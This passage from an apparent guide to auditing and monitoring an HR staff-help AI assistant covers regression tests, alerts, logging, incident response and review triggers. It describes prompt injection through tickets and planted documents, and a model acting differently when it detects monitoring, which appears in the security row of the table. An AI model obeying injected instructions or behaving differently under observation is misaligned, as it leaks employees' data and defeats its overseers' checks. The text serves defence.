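A change in the mix of findings could have had a similar effect. SQL injection was the most common finding in the 2024 tests, and prompt injection was the most common named type in 2026. Developers can often fix an SQL injection with a small code change, so the average repair time could rise even if customers fixed each type as quickly as before. This would partly support Cobalt's explanation, since prompt injection is harder to fix, but it wouldn't show that customers had become more ambitious.

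To test its explanation, Cobalt would have to publish repair times for each type of finding, grouped by test year and with open findings included. Until it does, harder repairs are one plausible cause among several. The rise is also less dramatic when compared with other software, because 36 days is about as long as repairs take there, and the 19 days in 2025 was unusually short.

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, blames the low resolution rate largely on flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix. He advises customers to block the model's access to data instead of waiting for vendors. The 2025 report also cites late involvement of security teams, lack of expertise and deliberate acceptance of risk. Unresolved findings may therefore include some that a company has forgotten, some that it has accepted and some that it has made much less dangerous by removing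 a permission, and the percentages don't separate them.

The company could track its own fixes by half-life, the time it takes to resolve half of all findings, including those still open. Cobalt prefers this measure in *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). In its data, the half-life of high-risk findings is 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. Only 38.4% of AI findings have been resolved, so on a simple count they haven't reached the halfway point as a group.

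Managers may not know whether their company meets its repair deadlines. In the survey for the 2026 report, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met them, but only 15% of the practitioners who did the work agreed. Checking the retest evidence for each finding would settle such a disagreement.

### Regression tests before each release

A repair can disappear when someone rewrites the email tool or restores an old configuration. The company therefore keeps the tests for A, B and C as regression tests and reruns them before every release. The developers add ordinary tasks so that a system that refuses every request fails the tests.

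Tests of code and tests of model behaviour need different rules. If the email tool accepts an outside address even once, the release stops. How often the model obeys an instruction in a ticket is a rate, so the company can learn little from one failure. In the original test, the model obeyed in 4% of attempts, measured by whether it sent the code word. The company might run 100 trials before each release and investigate if the model obeys ten times or more. If the rate were still 4%, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

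That threshold detects large changes more reliably than small ones. If a new model obeys 15% of the time, the test detects the change in about 94% of releases. If the rate only doubles to 8%, that falls to about 28%. To detect smaller changes, the company can run more trials or combine the results of several releases with the same model. A doubling matters less than it would have before the repair, because the code rejects the outside email even when the model obeys.

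Attackers will eventually write tickets that aren't in the test set. Someone should add new ones a few times a year, from published attacks and the company's own logs, but keep the old ones as a fixed baseline. Without that baseline, a higher attack success rate could mean either a weaker assistant or better attacks.

### Alerts and logs

After the repair, the assistant has no good reason to send email outside the company. Any attempt is therefore worth an alert, even though the code blocks it. Other useful alerts for this assistant are:

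- a search for HR files during the summary of an outsider's ticket;
- a burst of rejected tool calls from one account or one ticket;
- a database error from the ticket tool;
- any appearance of the invented director's salary, which the company leaves in a restricted folder as bait;
- a model version that differs from the one in the last test.

Each alert needs a person who receives it and a test that triggers it. If a tester triggers an alert on a Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, an attacker could also go unnoticed all weekend.

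Eykholt and colleagues observed that conventional logging records an agent's actions but rarely prevents them, because checking actions beforehand would slow the agent down. A log entry is enough when an agent assigns a ticket to the wrong category, but outgoing payroll data should be checked before it is sent, since a short delay is acceptable there.

The application gives every request an identifier and records it with the prompt, the retrieved passages, each tool call and the model version, so that an investigator can trace an email back to its sources. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match the chat, search and mail logs by time, which becomes guesswork when hundreds of employees use the assistant at once. Eykholt and colleagues note that commercial agents often run across several machines and services, which makes tracing harder than in an open-source agent on one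 computer. Tools such as OpenTelemetry and Langfuse record these traces.

Full logs would contain a second copy of the payroll data. The company can store the identifiers of retrieved files instead of their text, restrict access to the rest of the logs and delete them after a fixed period. That period should be long enough to investigate a document that takes effect weeks after it was planted.

### Incidents, users, access and contracts

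The company can use its existing incident procedure for the assistant, with a few additions. The person on call should be able to switch off a single tool, because suspending the whole assistant is a harder decision at night. Responders save the document index, the stored memory and the relevant conversations before cleaning up, since any of these may contain the attacker's text. They then search for the same text elsewhere, remove it at its source, replace any exposed credentials and find out whose data left the company. The privacy officer decides whether the law requires a notification. The team adds the attack to the regression set before turning the tool back on.

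It isn't always clear whom to tell outside the company. Participants in the workshops behind NIST's AI 800-4 (Rao et al., 2026) said they were still unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional flaw. The company should agree with its provider in advance on whom to contact.

Guidance for users should be short and specific to their work. HR officers need to know that a ticket can contain instructions meant for the assistant, that a summary may repeat a false claim, and how to report something odd. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute for a way to report problems. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to reply. Reports should also reach the people who already handle incidents. Veterans Affairs began to arrange this when it gave its patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI.

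The owner regularly compares the assistant's actual permissions with the approved system map, for example every quarter. This access review covers the list of tools, the database account, the service accounts and a sample of shared folders. It should also cover the developers' access, since a temporary administrator account from the repair of C may still exist.

Some protection depends on the provider's contract. Cobalt recommends that contracts define who is responsible for security and how the parties respond to incidents involving AI components. For the staff-help assistant, useful terms would be:

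- notice before the provider changes or retires a model version, with time to run the regression tests;
- the right to stay on a fixed version during that time;
- prompt notice of incidents that affect the company's data;
- limits on how long the provider stores prompts and answers;
- permission to repeat the security tests.

A small customer may get only some of these. If the provider won't promise notice of model changes, the company can run a short set of tests every day and look for a sudden change in the results.

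### What nobody can monitor well yet

AI 800-4 sorts monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to the staff-help assistant and lists the main difficulties Rao and colleagues collected from their workshops and the literature.

| Category | A possible check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Ask 50 questions with known answers every week | Few real questions come with a verified answer, and gradual decline is hard to detect |
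| Operations | Track response times, failures and costs | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Read a sample of conversations and error reports | Logs don't reveal what users intended or how far they trusted the answer |
| Security | Watch tool calls and rerun attacks | A model may behave differently when it can detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Compare use with company policy and the provider's terms | Rules change often and differ between countries |
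| Large-scale impacts | Compare error reports from different groups of employees | Harm spread thinly over many people may not appear in any single report |

The first difficulty affects security too. If the assistant gives the wrong number of leave days, the cause could be a planted document, an outdated policy or an ordinary mistake by the model. Without a verified answer to compare it with, the company may not notice the error. Fifty known questions cover a small part of what 4,000 employees ask, so a clean weekly result provides little evidence about other subjects.

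Workshop participants also wanted baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act, but had no agreed way to set them. The threshold of ten in 100 suggested above is based on the company's own test and on how many false alarms the team can tolerate, so another deployer would need a different number.

People can review only a small part of what a busy system does, and models that review the rest also make errors. Participants were unsure how to divide the work between people and models. For this assistant, code can check every tool call with little compute, so people can read the conversations about pay, illness and dismissal, where a wrong answer does the most harm.

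AI 800-4 collects problems and doesn't test solutions. A deployer can use its definitions to find gaps in a monitoring plan, but can't learn from the document which alerts would have caught a real attack.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

According to Rao and colleagues, when to monitor and which events should prompt a new evaluation are still open questions in the field, but a deployer has to decide both. Five kinds of change alter the facts that the first audit of the staff-help assistant relied on.

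| Change | What may no longer hold | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | How often the model follows instructions in tickets | All tests of model behaviour, with a new baseline |
| Data source | Who can write to the index and whose files the search returns | Permission checks and planted documents |
| Tool, or new rights for an old one | The most harm a successful injection can do | The system map, the authorisation and direct calls to the tool |
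| User group | Who might attack, what they ask and whose data is at risk | The attackers' table and tests for leaks between users |
| Incident, here or in a similar product | An assumption that a control would work | The route of the attack, then other routes like it |

The review can be scaled to the size of the change. A new model version may need two days of retesting and no new interviews. Opening the assistant to customers would need almost a full audit, because strangers could then use the chat page and a rude answer would become public.

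Small changes are easier to miss. Workshop participants asked when an AI feature inside a commercial product becomes too minor to monitor separately. For a security review, what the feature can access matters more than its size. A new button that rewrites text the user has selected adds little risk, but a small update that lets the assistant read calendar invitations gives every outsider who can send one a new way to attack the system.

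The release form can include a question about whether any of the five has changed, and the owner of the assistant signs the answer. The company should also set a date for the next review, at most a year away, because some changes never appear on a release form. Employees keep sharing folders, moving between departments and finding new uses for the assistant, so the permission checks from the first audit can fail even if the code has not changed.
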